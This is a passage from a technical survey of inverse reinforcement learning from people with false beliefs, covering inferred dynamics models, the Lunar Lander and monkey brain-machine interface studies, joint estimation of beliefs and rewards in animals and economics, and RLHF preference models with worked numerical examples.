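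In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a general algorithm on the observation that actions that look bad under the real dynamics may be nearly optimal under the dynamics the person believes in. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have steered correctly for a dry one. The paper also cites an experiment by Caramazza and colleagues (1981), in which people's judgments about moving objects tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. Reddy and colleagues tested their algorithm on 12 people playing a video game.

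### Inverse soft Q-learning

Programs usually learn dynamics from records of a state, an action and the state that followed. These records show what happened, not what the person expected to happen, so they don't reveal a false belief. The program has to infer the person's expectation from the action they chose.

In Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, the learner observes a person on several training tasks and knows the reward R_i for each task i. The person's beliefs stay the same across tasks, so the learner fits one internal dynamics model T_φ to all of them. The person's values should then satisfy the soft Bellman equation under the believed dynamics:

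Q_i(s,a) = E_{s′∼T_φ}[R_i(s,a,s′) + γV_i(s′)]

Here V_i is the soft value of a state, as before. The method keeps Boltzmann noise but applies it to the values the person would compute from their own beliefs, as the model of Evans and colleagues does.

Solving the Bellman equation again for every candidate belief would be slow, so the algorithm adjusts the Q-values and the dynamics together to minimize

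−Σ_i Σ_(s,a) log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ_i Σ_s,a δ_i(s,a)²

The first sum runs over the observed actions and is small when the Q-values make those actions likely. It can't identify beliefs on its own, because some set of Q-values fits any behavior. The second sum connects the Q-values to beliefs through the soft Bellman error δ_i(s,a), which is the difference between a Q-value and the value that the believed dynamics imply for that action. For the risky route, a Q-value of 5.4 fits the demonstrator's choices. A believed chance of 0.5 implies a value of 3, so δ is 2.4, while a believed chance of 0.9 makes δ zero.

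The constant ρ sets how heavily the objective penalizes violations of the Bellman equation. Reddy and colleagues describe the equation as a constraint that the penalty enforces approximately. One of the NIPS reviews of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) recommended presenting the two sums simply as two terms to minimize, since it is optimistic to assume that δ can reach zero everywhere.

In tasks with continuous positions and speeds, the algorithm can't check every state, so it checks a sample of states that a random controller visits. It also assumes that the person expects exactly one next state after each action, so it can't represent a person who is unsure what an action will do.

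The formula has no separate β, so the scale of the known rewards fixes the amount of noise, and a learner can mistake a careless person for a misinformed one. For example, someone may know that the risky route succeeds half the time but have a β of 0.5. The route is worth 1 less than the safe option, so the log odds of taking it are −0.5, and they take it 38% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 solves 6p − 4 = −0.5 and concludes that they believe the chance of success is 0.58. With a second task, the learner could avoid this error by fitting β as well. If the safe option drops from 4 to 2, this person's log odds rise by 1, but they would rise by 2 if β were 1.

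### Why one task is not enough

Even when the learner knows the reward, many beliefs can explain the same behavior. With a single task, the learner could fit the behavior perfectly by supposing that, in every state, the person believes the action they take leads straight to the goal and the others don't. Supposing that the person expects every action to lead to the goal would fit poorly, because such a person would choose among the actions at random.

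Such explanations are harder to maintain with more tasks, because the learner must explain the person's actions in all of them with one internal dynamics model. Suppose a person on a grid presses "left" when the target is two squares to the east. The learner could infer that the person believes "left" moves two squares east. But if the person also presses "left" when the target is one square to the east, that move would overshoot. A belief that "left" moves one square east explains both choices.

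Reddy and colleagues also tried a restriction that they call the action intent prior:

T_φ(s′|s,a) = Σ_b T_real(s′|s,b) f_φ(b|s,a)

Here f_φ(b|s,a) is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s intends to produce the real effect of action b. The learner fits f_φ instead of the dynamics directly, so the believed next states can only be ones that some action really leads to. This rules out jumps across the grid.

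The restriction suits someone who has mixed up the buttons, but it excludes other false beliefs. On the risky route, each action's real chance of reaching the goal is at most 0.5, so any mixture of real effects also gives at most 0.5. A learner with this prior could therefore never discover that the demonstrator believes the chance is 0.9.

### Simulated users with false beliefs

The first simulations used a 7-by-7 grid in which any of the 49 squares could be the target, giving up to 49 training tasks. The simulated users confused the effects of the four movement keys. One user's confusion was the same everywhere, while the other's varied from square to square. The learner got 1,000 demonstrations per task.

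The learned dynamics became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The uniform mix-up was much easier to learn because every square provides evidence about the same four keys. The action intent prior helped with the uniform mix-up, but its effect was inconsistent when the mix-up varied.

A second simulation had continuous states. The user moved a point toward a target with arrow keys that changed the point's velocity, but believed that the keys moved the point directly and that inertia didn't exist. Each key press added 0.01 to the velocity. After eight presses from rest, the point has traveled 0.28 and is moving at 0.08 per step, so its next position is 0.36. It would jump over a target at 0.32 with a radius of 0.02. The user's paths swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. From 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks, the learner recovered both parts of the false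 belief.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether knowing the user's beliefs improves reward inference, using the grid and the uniform mix-up. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a policy optimized for it would earn. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed that the user knew the real dynamics. For example, if the "left" key really moves the user down, a user who wants to go left keeps ending up at the bottom of the grid, and the algorithm wrongly infers that being there is rewarding. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when it used the user's believed dynamics, learned from the training tasks.

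A variant of SERD, an algorithm by Herman and colleagues that estimates rewards and dynamics simultaneously, did better than a random policy but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They also report that their own algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the right dynamics then usually becomes too difficult.

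One of the NIPS reviewers found the comparison with standard IRL somewhat unfair because the two methods make such different assumptions. The objection has some force, since a user who has the keys completely mixed up is about the worst case for an algorithm that assumes correct beliefs. The reviewer asked what would happen if the beliefs were only slightly wrong, which the simulation doesn't show. It does show that the two-stage method works when, as the method assumes, the user plans well, has one fixed false belief, and acts on it in tasks with known rewards.

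### Twelve players and nine landing sites

To test whether people fit this description, Reddy and colleagues used Lunar Lander, the game in which Hong and colleagues later trained a policy to imitate 10 players. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. The flags could be in nine places, which gave the learner nine tasks with known rewards.

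The 12 participants practiced for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Some had assistance first and others second, so that practice would not favor either condition. The learner used five unassisted rounds per landing site from each player, far fewer than the 1,000 per task in the simulations.

Seven settings, such as engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. Game speed is how much time the physics advances at each step. A lower speed means weaker forces and slower motion. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of the settings and fitted the probability that each one describes what players believe. Game speed mattered much more than the other six settings, so for their main result they varied it alone and kept the rest at their real values.

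The players' actions fitted a slower version of the game better than the real one. This agrees with the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity and therefore often crashed into the ground. But slowing the game weakens every force, so the result isn't specific to gravity.

The assistant uses the learned model to replace the player's action a_h with another action:

a = argmin_a′ D(T_φ(·|s,a_h) ‖ T_real(·|s,a′))

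D is the KL divergence. The assistant infers what the player expects to happen next, then takes the action whose real effect is closest to that expectation. If a player fires a thruster expecting a gentle push, the assistant picks the action that really produces one. This method doesn't require knowing where the player wants to land.

Players succeeded significantly more often with assistance (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). Reddy and colleagues plot each player's success and crash rates but don't state the averages. With two conditions and 12 players, the F values imply that the average change was about three times the standard deviation of the changes across players, for both successes and crashes. Nearly every player must therefore have improved, but the size of the improvement can't be calculated from the F values.

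Players also rated both conditions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

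All the differences are significant except the one for "My actions were carried out." Players felt much more strongly that the game was doing what they intended when the assistant was overriding their inputs. They still tended to report crashing, so the game was easier with assistance but still not easy.

With assistance, the lander's average speed fell by 30% and actions per minute rose from 18 to 84. Reddy and colleagues credit the faster switching between thrusters with helping players keep the lander stable.

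### A false belief or slow reactions

Reddy and colleagues treat the success of the assistance as evidence that the learned dynamics match a player's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an assistant that slows the lander down and makes fast corrections could help almost anyone, whatever they believe about gravity. The study compared assistance only with no assistance. A third condition, in which the assistant used an arbitrary slow game speed instead of the learned one, would have tested whether the learned beliefs mattered.

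A NIPS reviewer suggested that players might instead understand the game but be unable to choose the right actions quickly enough. Suppose the lander is falling at 10 meters per second and the engine can slow it by 5 meters per second each second. The lander needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. A player who knows this but reacts 0.2 seconds late fires the engine at a height of about 8 meters and crashes. Firing at 8 meters would be correct if the engine slowed the lander by 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 meters per second each second. A learner that ignores reaction time therefore infers that the player overestimates the braking by 25%, or equivalently that they underestimate gravity.

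Delays of this size are realistic. *A Review of Sensory Feedback in Upper-Limb Prostheses* puts the delay in human sensory feedback at roughly 50 to 300 milliseconds. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes how a controller that relies on delayed feedback keeps pushing after reaching its target, overshoots, and overshoots again on the way back. The simulated user who didn't believe in inertia moved similarly.

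The two explanations make different predictions at other speeds. At 20 meters per second, the lander needs 40 meters to stop. The player with slow reactions fires at 36 meters, while the player who overestimates the braking fires at 32. A learner could use this difference to tell them apart only if its model included a reaction delay. In the Lunar Lander study, every candidate explanation was a setting of the game's physics, so the learner could explain slow reactions only as a false belief.

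Reddy and colleagues trained each player's assistant on unassisted rounds from earlier players, because some players had assistance before they had played without it. They later fitted a model to each player's own rounds and found that it matched the one from the pooled data. People may share a false intuition about falling objects, but they also all take time to react, so this match fits both explanations.

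The faster switching doesn't help decide between them, because players of the same game also switched between actions faster with an assistant that had no model of their beliefs. Reddy (2022) describes that assistant in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*. It learns by trial and error and makes minimal assumptions about how users behave.

A more direct test would be to pause the game and ask players where the lander will be a second later. Players with a false belief should get this wrong even with plenty of time, whereas players who are merely slow should get it right. The answer affects how to help them, because explaining the physics might correct a false belief but wouldn't speed up anyone's reactions. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation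 is too demanding, in which case explaining the physics wouldn't help either.

### What the method requires

Nobody inferred an unknown reward from the players' behavior, so the evidence that learned beliefs improve reward inference comes only from the simulated grid. A NIPS reviewer suggested adding a task in which players hover instead of landing, which would have shown whether beliefs learned from landing help infer a different goal.

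The method also needs accurate rewards for the training tasks. The players knew they had to land between the flags, and on average they rated their understanding of the task at 6.42 out of 7. But the reward function also penalized speed and tilt during flight. If a player didn't mind tilting, the learner would have to attribute the tilt to a false belief about the physics. This is the reverse of the usual problem in IRL, where a false belief distorts the inferred reward.

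The person's beliefs must stay fixed while the learner collects its data. Reddy and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for someone who has practiced with a system but still finds it unintuitive. It is less reasonable for beginners, who may correct their beliefs after each crash.

Finally, the beliefs have to be simple. Reddy and colleagues say their models for continuous tasks have at most seven parameters, although their appendix lists eight for the moving point. They expect larger models to need better ways to rule out spurious beliefs than using several tasks and the action intent prior. Models this small may be enough for a video game, but are unlikely to capture a student's beliefs about how a thesis gets written.

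### An earlier test with brain signals

Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, had already estimated the internal dynamics model of a monkey controlling a computer cursor through a brain-machine interface, which converts recorded brain activity into movement. This setting is convenient because the experimenters choose the conversion, so they know the real dynamics exactly, and they also know which target the monkey is trying to reach. Their algorithm estimated the feedback delay together with the internal model, so it could account for the effects of delay without attributing them to a false belief. The recovered model differed from the real dynamics and explained the monkey's brain signals significantly better than the real dynamics did.

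In a follow-up with two monkeys, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) fitted a model to some attempts and tested it on others. When they used the recovered model instead of the interface's real conversion to interpret the brain activity, the aiming errors shrank by about 65%. On many attempts where the cursor wandered, the monkey's commands would have sent it straight to the target if the interface had worked the way the monkey seemed to expect.

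These experiments also show that a delay doesn't have to cause errors. The monkeys' brain activity took 100 to 133 milliseconds to respond to a new target, but their commands pointed toward the target most accurately when measured from the cursor's current position, rather than from where they had last seen it, so they were evidently predicting its movement. Lunar Lander players might do the same with enough practice, though prediction wouldn't help them press keys any faster.

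The reviewers asked Golub and colleagues whether the recovered model was a belief or just a conversion that happened to cancel out noise in the brain signals. The researchers simulated a monkey with correct beliefs and the same kind of noise as the real monkeys. For this simulated monkey, the real conversion fitted better than the recovered model, the opposite of what they had found in the real data.

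The experimenters also changed the conversion partway through 36 sessions with one monkey, and the recovered model gradually moved toward the new conversion. In most of those sessions they later restored the old conversion, and the model moved back. A belief should change this way as the animal learns, and these shifts are better evidence than an improvement in performance. A similar experiment in Lunar Lander would change gravity and test whether the recovered beliefs slowly followed.

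But the monkey experiments relied on much richer data than a reward learner usually has. Golub and colleagues recorded an average of 26 groups of neurons per session in one monkey and 39 in the other. Many different patterns of activity produce the same cursor movement, so the activity can reveal an intention that can't be seen in the movement alone. When the researchers fitted their model to only the cursor's movements, it no longer explained the errors.

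## Estimating beliefs and rewards together: animals, software users and economic data

In the monkey and Lunar Lander experiments, researchers could recover beliefs because they knew what the monkey or the player was trying to do. Outside the laboratory, a learner often knows neither the goal nor the beliefs. In the risky-route example, with β = 1 and a safe option worth 4, the learner can infer from the demonstrator's choices only that the believed chance of success times the value of the goal is 5.4. A belief of 0.9 and a goal worth 6 fit those choices, but so do a belief of 0.5 and a goal worth 10.8. To estimate both, the learner needs a wider range of choices or some reason to favor certain beliefs.

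### One likelihood for rewards and beliefs

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the general problem. The learner has three unknowns: the demonstrator's reward r, the dynamics T_φ that the demonstrator believes in, and the real dynamics T_real. It looks for the combination that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely, by maximizing

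Σ log π(a|s; r, T_φ) + Σ log T_real(s′|s,a)

Both sums run over the recorded steps. The first measures how well the reward and the beliefs explain the demonstrator's actions, where π is the policy that follows from the soft Bellman equation. The second measures how well the estimated real dynamics explain what happened next. The algorithm improves all the estimates together by gradient ascent, which requires computing how each Q-value would change if the reward or a belief changed slightly. Those changes satisfy a recursive equation much like the Bellman equation, and Herman and colleagues prove that applying it repeatedly converges to the correct solution.

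The demonstrator's beliefs appear only in the first sum, so the learner gets no evidence about them from what happened after each action. It has to infer them from the actions, but a different reward can often explain the same choices.

In their experiment, Herman and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that the demonstrator knows the real dynamics, which makes T_φ and T_real the same. The demonstrator's actions are then evidence about those dynamics, even in places the demonstrator never went. If a well-informed hiker keeps taking long detours around a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross.

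The demonstrator was a simulated traveler on a map made from a satellite image. Its moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. The reward had only two weights, one for the brightness of the ground in the image and one for reaching the goal, while the dynamics had 45 parameters. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the traveler's behavior than two methods that estimated the dynamics from the recorded moves alone. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately and predicted behavior better on a second map.

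The traveler had no false beliefs, so this experiment shows only that a well-informed demonstrator's choices can reveal the dynamics. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation of mixed-up keys, a variant of the algorithm did much worse than their two-stage method.

### A prior that favors accurate beliefs

A compromise is to assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are probably close to the truth. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a prior that favors beliefs under which the recorded transitions were likely. The learner maximizes the average over the recorded steps of

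log π(a|s; r, T_φ) + λ log T_φ(s′|s,a)

The constant λ expresses how accurate the designer thinks the demonstrator's beliefs are. With λ = 0, the demonstrator could believe anything. As λ grows, the believed dynamics have to match the recorded transitions more closely. Setting λ = 1 gives the same objective as the experiment by Herman and colleagues. (Wei and colleagues compare that method to a λ near 0, which describes its general version, with separate beliefs.)

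In the risky-route example, the prior alone determines which belief the learner infers. Every pair of belief and goal value whose product is 5.4 explains the choices equally well, so any λ above 0 selects the belief that best matches the outcomes. If half the attempts succeed, the learner concludes that the demonstrator believes the chance of success is 0.5 and that the goal is worth 10.8. A learner that assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are correct infers the same wrong reward.

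λ makes a gradual difference once the choices also contain evidence about the belief. Suppose that half of the demonstrator's choices are on the risky route and the other half are between the goal for certain and an option worth 8. With plenty of data, the estimates are:

| λ | Inferred belief (really 0.9) | Inferred value of the goal (really 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 6.7 |
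| 10 | 0.57 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 7.2 |

More data would not bring the lower rows closer to the truth. An ordinary prior loses influence as evidence accumulates, but this one adds a term for every recorded transition, so it grows as fast as the evidence from the actions. If a designer picks a high λ for an overconfident demonstrator, the estimate will stay biased no matter how many transitions the learner observes.

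Wei and colleagues mainly wanted a policy that works well, and for that purpose a high λ has an advantage. They show that when the believed dynamics are accurate wherever the demonstrator went, maximizing the likelihood (with later steps discounted) is nearly the same as maximizing

E_data[total reward] − E[V(s₀)]

The first term is the reward the demonstrator collected in the recorded behavior. V(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state under the estimated dynamics. The learner can increase the difference by lowering V(s₀), and it can do this by estimating that actions the demonstrator never tried would turn out badly, which the recorded transitions don't rule out.

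Suppose a delivery driver always takes the bridge and never the tunnel, although the tunnel looks shorter. The driver's records contain nothing about the tunnel. A well-informed driver would probably use it if it were open, so the learner's best explanation is that it is blocked. A policy trained on these estimates will take the bridge too. Earlier methods needed a specially designed penalty to keep a policy away from unfamiliar situations, but here the caution follows from the prior that the driver is well informed. If the driver wrongly believes that the tunnel is closed, the records will look the same and the policy will avoid an open tunnel.

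The experimental results are consistent with this analysis. On a 5-by-5 grid with the reward in one corner, the researchers expressed each inferred reward as a set of probabilities over the 25 squares, with a perfect answer assigning 1 to the corner. The learner assigned it 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10, but only 0.21 with λ = 0.001. At that lowest value, its estimated dynamics also included impossible diagonal moves, mostly toward the goal, which accounted for part of the demonstrator's behavior. A learner that estimated the dynamics first and then the reward assigned 0.36 to the corner.

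Wei and colleagues also tested two versions of their method on simulated robots, using ten expert demonstrations and a larger set of recorded movements. These versions outperformed the earlier methods in six of nine combinations of robot and dataset. The experts were skilled programs, which suits a prior favoring accurate beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

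### A forager with its own model of the world

Neuroscientists estimate beliefs and rewards together for a different reason. An animal in an experiment may look irrational because it is solving a slightly different problem from the one the experimenter set. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that the animal acts almost optimally given its own assumptions about the task and its own costs, and they infer both from its behavior.

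Their example is a foraging task with two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random. The animal can't see the food, but a color on the box gives an ambiguous hint. The animal can walk between the boxes, rest in the middle, or press a button to open the box in front of it. It has two kinds of belief: an estimate of whether each box contains food now, which changes at every step, and fixed assumptions about how often food comes and goes.

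Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forager with these false assumptions:

| Setting | Real value (box 1, box 2) | Forager's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.08 |
| Two settings that determine the colors | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.66 |

The forager's reward was 1 for food, 0.2 for resting in the middle, −0.3 for pressing the button and −0.2 for each step of walking. Setting the food reward to 1 fixes the scale of the others.

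A simplified forager shows how these assumptions can look like a different reward. Suppose it stands at box 1, ignores the colors, and presses the button as soon as it believes the chance of food exceeds the button's cost, which is 0.3. Just after a press, the box is certainly empty. Under the forager's assumptions, if the chance of food now is b, the chance one step later is 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b). This gives 0.20 after one step and 0.34 after two, so the forager presses after two steps. With correct assumptions, the chances would be 0.15, 0.27 and 0.37, and it would wait for three. A learner that assumes the forager's beliefs are correct would infer from the press after two steps that the button's cost is between 0.15 and 0.27.

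The method infers the forager's assumptions and costs together, from its actions and everything it saw. It starts with a guess at both and works out what the forager probably believed at each step. It then adjusts the guess to make the recorded actions more likely, and repeats until the estimates settle. From 5,000 time steps, the method approximately recovered the forager's parameters. It overestimated how often the forager expected food to appear and underestimated how often the forager expected it to disappear. A higher estimated cost for pressing the button compensated for these errors.

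Wu and colleagues then simulated a new forager with the inferred parameters. It chose actions about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited similar times between presses, so the inferred parameters describe the behavior well. But errors in the inferred beliefs and costs could cancel out and also produce a close match, so the comparison can't confirm that the inferred beliefs are correct. Wu and colleagues expect the remaining errors to shrink with more data.

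*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to continuous movement. Its algorithm trains one neural network to act well under a range of possible assumptions and costs, then searches that range for the combination that best explains the recorded actions. It therefore doesn't have to solve a new planning problem for each combination it tries. The algorithm recovered the assumptions of simulated agents within the error expected from limited data, but the designer has to know in advance what range of assumptions to train on.

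Recordings from a real animal's brain could provide a check on its inferred beliefs that behavior can't. In a seminar abstract, Pitkow describes a first step with an artificial neural network trained on a more general version of the foraging task. The researchers inferred the network's beliefs from its behavior and then identified the activity inside the network that implemented them. This is easier in an artificial network because researchers can record every unit, but success there doesn't establish that an animal's brain represents the same beliefs.

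Recordings from animals support a more limited claim. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* found that mice based their expectations on their own previous actions rather than on previous stimuli. These expectations predicted the mice's choices, particularly when the stimulus had no contrast, and brain activity reflected them in regions ranging from early visual areas to motor areas. *Constraints on neural redundancy* adds that an animal's internal model of a brain-machine interface can differ from the real interface even when the animal controls it proficiently. Golub and colleagues infer such models from activity in the motor cortex, which probably receives the internal model's output but doesn't necessarily compute it. The interface recordings don't show that a method can separate an animal's beliefs from its costs when both are unknown.

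### Forgetting and inattention

A learner can also model the process that produces a false belief, which may take far fewer parameters than modeling the belief directly. *More Than Irrational* does this for a simulated, forgetful user of an AI assistant. The user looks at an object in a room, walks down a hallway and must turn toward the matching object at the end. The user's memory of the object can fade or change on the way, and the user then acts sensibly on the faulty memory.

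Forgetting produces a different pattern of mistakes from random slips. Suppose a user has a 5% chance per step of forgetting which way to turn, and guesses left or right after forgetting. The user turns the wrong way 11% of the time after a hallway of 5 steps, and 32% of the time after 20 steps. A user who merely slips at the turn would make mistakes at the same rate in both hallways.

The learner's problem is hard because a changed memory alters the user's beliefs about everything that happened since, and the number of possible memory histories grows explosively with time. The algorithm therefore keeps a limited set of guesses about how forgetful the user is and simulates several possible memories for each. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses and memories that made that action likely. This method recovered the memory limits of simulated users in fewer than 100 steps.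 An assistant could use the result to decide whether a reminder is enough or the user needs directions. But the learner was given the task, the dynamics and the form of forgetting, and had to estimate only its severity.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model people who plan as if some objects weren't there. A driver from southern California, for example, may have learned to pay no attention to ice. In their model, the driver chooses a set of objects C to notice at the start of a trip, with probability

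P(C|s) ∝ exp(V(s,π_C) − |C| + H(C))

V(s,π_C) is the real value of the plan the driver would make after noticing only those objects, and |C| is the number of objects, so each object takes 1 unit of effort. H(C) is the driver's bias toward noticing or ignoring particular kinds of object. The randomness applies to what the driver notices, so a driver who overlooks the ice overlooks it for the whole trip.

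The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 trips. The rewards were known: 100 points for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone and −100 for hitting a parked car. Ice had no penalty of its own, but it made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The method estimated a bias to ignore cones more accurately than a bias to ignore parked cars.

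This is what the formula predicts. If noticing a cone improves the plan by 2 points at a cost of 1, an unbiased driver notices it 73% of the time, and a driver with a bias of −2 notices it 27% of the time. If noticing a parked car improves the plan by 50 points, both drivers almost always notice it, so the bias can't be inferred from their behavior. Estimates of a driver's bias may therefore be least reliable for the most dangerous objects. This does little harm as long as the danger outweighs the bias. The model does, however, assume that people somehow sense how useful it would be to notice an object before they notice it.

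Banerjee and colleagues took the rewards as given. If the learner had to infer them as well, a driver who crosses the ice might have overlooked it or might not much mind hitting a cone. In a study of YouTube comments that Rawat and Rust discuss, Hoiles and colleagues (2020) estimated both rewards and information costs. Their model assumes that users incur a cost when they learn about their situation, and it tests whether their choices are consistent with some combination of reward and information cost. Passing this test makes the model a possible explanation of the comments, but other explanations might pass as well.

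### What economists assume about beliefs

Economists have fitted their version of the softmax model, which includes private shocks, to real choices since the 1980s. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this version and the entropy-maximizing one cannot be distinguished using any record of behavior, so the economists' results about what can be inferred from behavior also apply to IRL.

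Governments can use these models to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and they have varied too little to show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated drivers' preferences under the existing taxes and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher gas tax left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced emissions.

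Economists have to add assumptions to draw such conclusions, because there are more unknowns than a policy can determine. With ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. The unknowns are 20 reward values, 180 probabilities for a full set of beliefs about the dynamics (nine for each of the 20 state-action pairs), and the discount factor.

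Even if the economist knows the beliefs and the discount factor, ten numbers can't determine 20, since choices depend only on differences in value. The usual solution is to assume that the reward for one action is known in every state, often by setting it to 0. The other rewards then follow from the Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust warn against treating this assumption as harmless. Suppose an economist gives going out a reward of 0 on every day of the week, but the student enjoys it more on Saturdays, when friends are free. The model will fit the student's behavior perfectly by assigning writing a lower reward on Saturdays. If the friends move away, it will wrongly predict that the student still avoids writing on Saturdays.

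In some settings, one option plausibly has a reward of 0. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serialized fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to pay for the next. They set the reward for leaving the story, and for everything afterward, to 0. This let them separate readers' enjoyment of a chapter from their hopes for later ones. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showed that some predictions are the same whichever reward the economist sets to 0, so the choice matters less to an analyst who needs only those predictions.

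The standard solution for beliefs is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's expectations match the actual dynamics. This amounts to an unlimited λ in the method of Wei and colleagues. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that never estimate the dynamics also make this assumption implicitly, because they use recorded transitions in place of people's expectations.

Suppose car buyers expect to spend $1,000 a year on fuel but really spend $1,500. An economist who assumes they know the real cost will find that they react to fuel costs only two thirds as strongly as to other costs, and will conclude that they care less about a dollar spent on fuel. If a gas tax then adds $300 a year and buyers underestimate it by the same proportion, they will react as if it were $200, as the economist's model predicts. But the economist will also estimate that the tax hurts them by only $200,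 when it really costs them $300.

This limits what a successful prediction can establish. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and by Lee and colleagues, in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would respond in a field experiment. Few of the IRL methods in this field have been tested this rigorously with people. But the model of the car buyers could also pass such a test and still be wrong about what the buyers want.

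### Replacing rational expectations

An economist who knows the reward can estimate beliefs instead of assuming them. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that Rust co-wrote with Anderson, Rosen and Wong (2025). The researchers set the server's reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They then inferred each server's beliefs about how serve direction affects the chance of winning, using a model that restricted the form of those beliefs. The servers did not play optimally, which the researchers attribute to distorted beliefs.

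If the players' beliefs were correct, the same serves would need a different explanation, such as a liking for wide serves unrelated to winning. Few people would believe that of a professional, which makes tennis such a favorable case. The study shows how the explanation of behavior changes when rational expectations are no longer assumed. It doesn't measure how much an estimated preference would change, because the researchers fixed the reward in advance. Mu and colleagues (2025) similarly attributed mistakes in laboratory experiments to beliefs that differ from those implied by Bayes' rule.

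When the reward is unknown, economists can ask people what they expect and use the answers in place of the real dynamics. On the risky route, the demonstrator's choices imply that belief times goal value is 5.4. If the demonstrator reports a 90% chance of success, the inferred goal value is 5.4/0.9 = 6, which is correct. A reported chance of 80% gives 6.75 and a reported certainty gives 5.4, both much closer to 6 than the 10.8 obtained by assuming rational expectations.

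It is harder to guarantee that the survey measures the beliefs people act on. Someone may report the official success rate and still feel sure they are the exception. A full model of the dynamics also contains far more probabilities than an interview can cover, so the economist has to ask about a few and fill in the rest. If people's choices still look like mistakes given their reported beliefs, they may have planned badly. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on distinguishing failures to optimize from irrational beliefs.

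## Mistaken judges: beliefs and biases in preference comparisons

Developers of language models and robots often infer rewards from people's preferences rather than their actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a judge compares two outputs, such as answers to a question or short clips of a robot, and picks the better one. A learner infers a reward from many such choices, and the developer trains the system to earn that reward. Judges don't have to do the task themselves, but they can still be wrong about what an output will lead to, and they may not see the whole output.

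The standard model of these choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β[G(A) − G(B)]))

G is the return, or total reward, of an output. The formula is the Boltzmann model with two options, since the log odds of choosing A are β × (G(A) − G(B)). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that if judges see everything and follow this formula, their choices determine every return up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. But here too the formula allows only for random errors, so a judge who consistently misreads the outputs will seem careless or seem to like the wrong things.

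### Judging an unfinished clip

A clip usually stops before the task is finished, so the judge has to guess what comes next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip, the robot takes one step to the left edge of a grid. In the other, it takes two steps toward the treasure. The first clip has the higher total reward so far, but most judges would prefer the second. A judge who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, might prefer the first.

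A learner can score a clip in three ways:

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t,a_t) | The rewards in the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q*(s_t,a_t) − V*(s_t)] | How far each action falls short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T) | The rewards in the clip plus what the judge expects after its last state |

Q* and V* are the values under optimal behavior. V can be any expectation, including a false one.

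The risky route shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose the judge shares the earlier demonstrator's values (6 for the goal, 4 for the safe option), β of 1 and overconfidence (0.9 instead of 0.5). One clip ends as a robot steps onto the risky route, and another shows it taking the safe option and finishing. The judge expects 5.4 from the first clip and 4 from the second, so they usually prefer the first.

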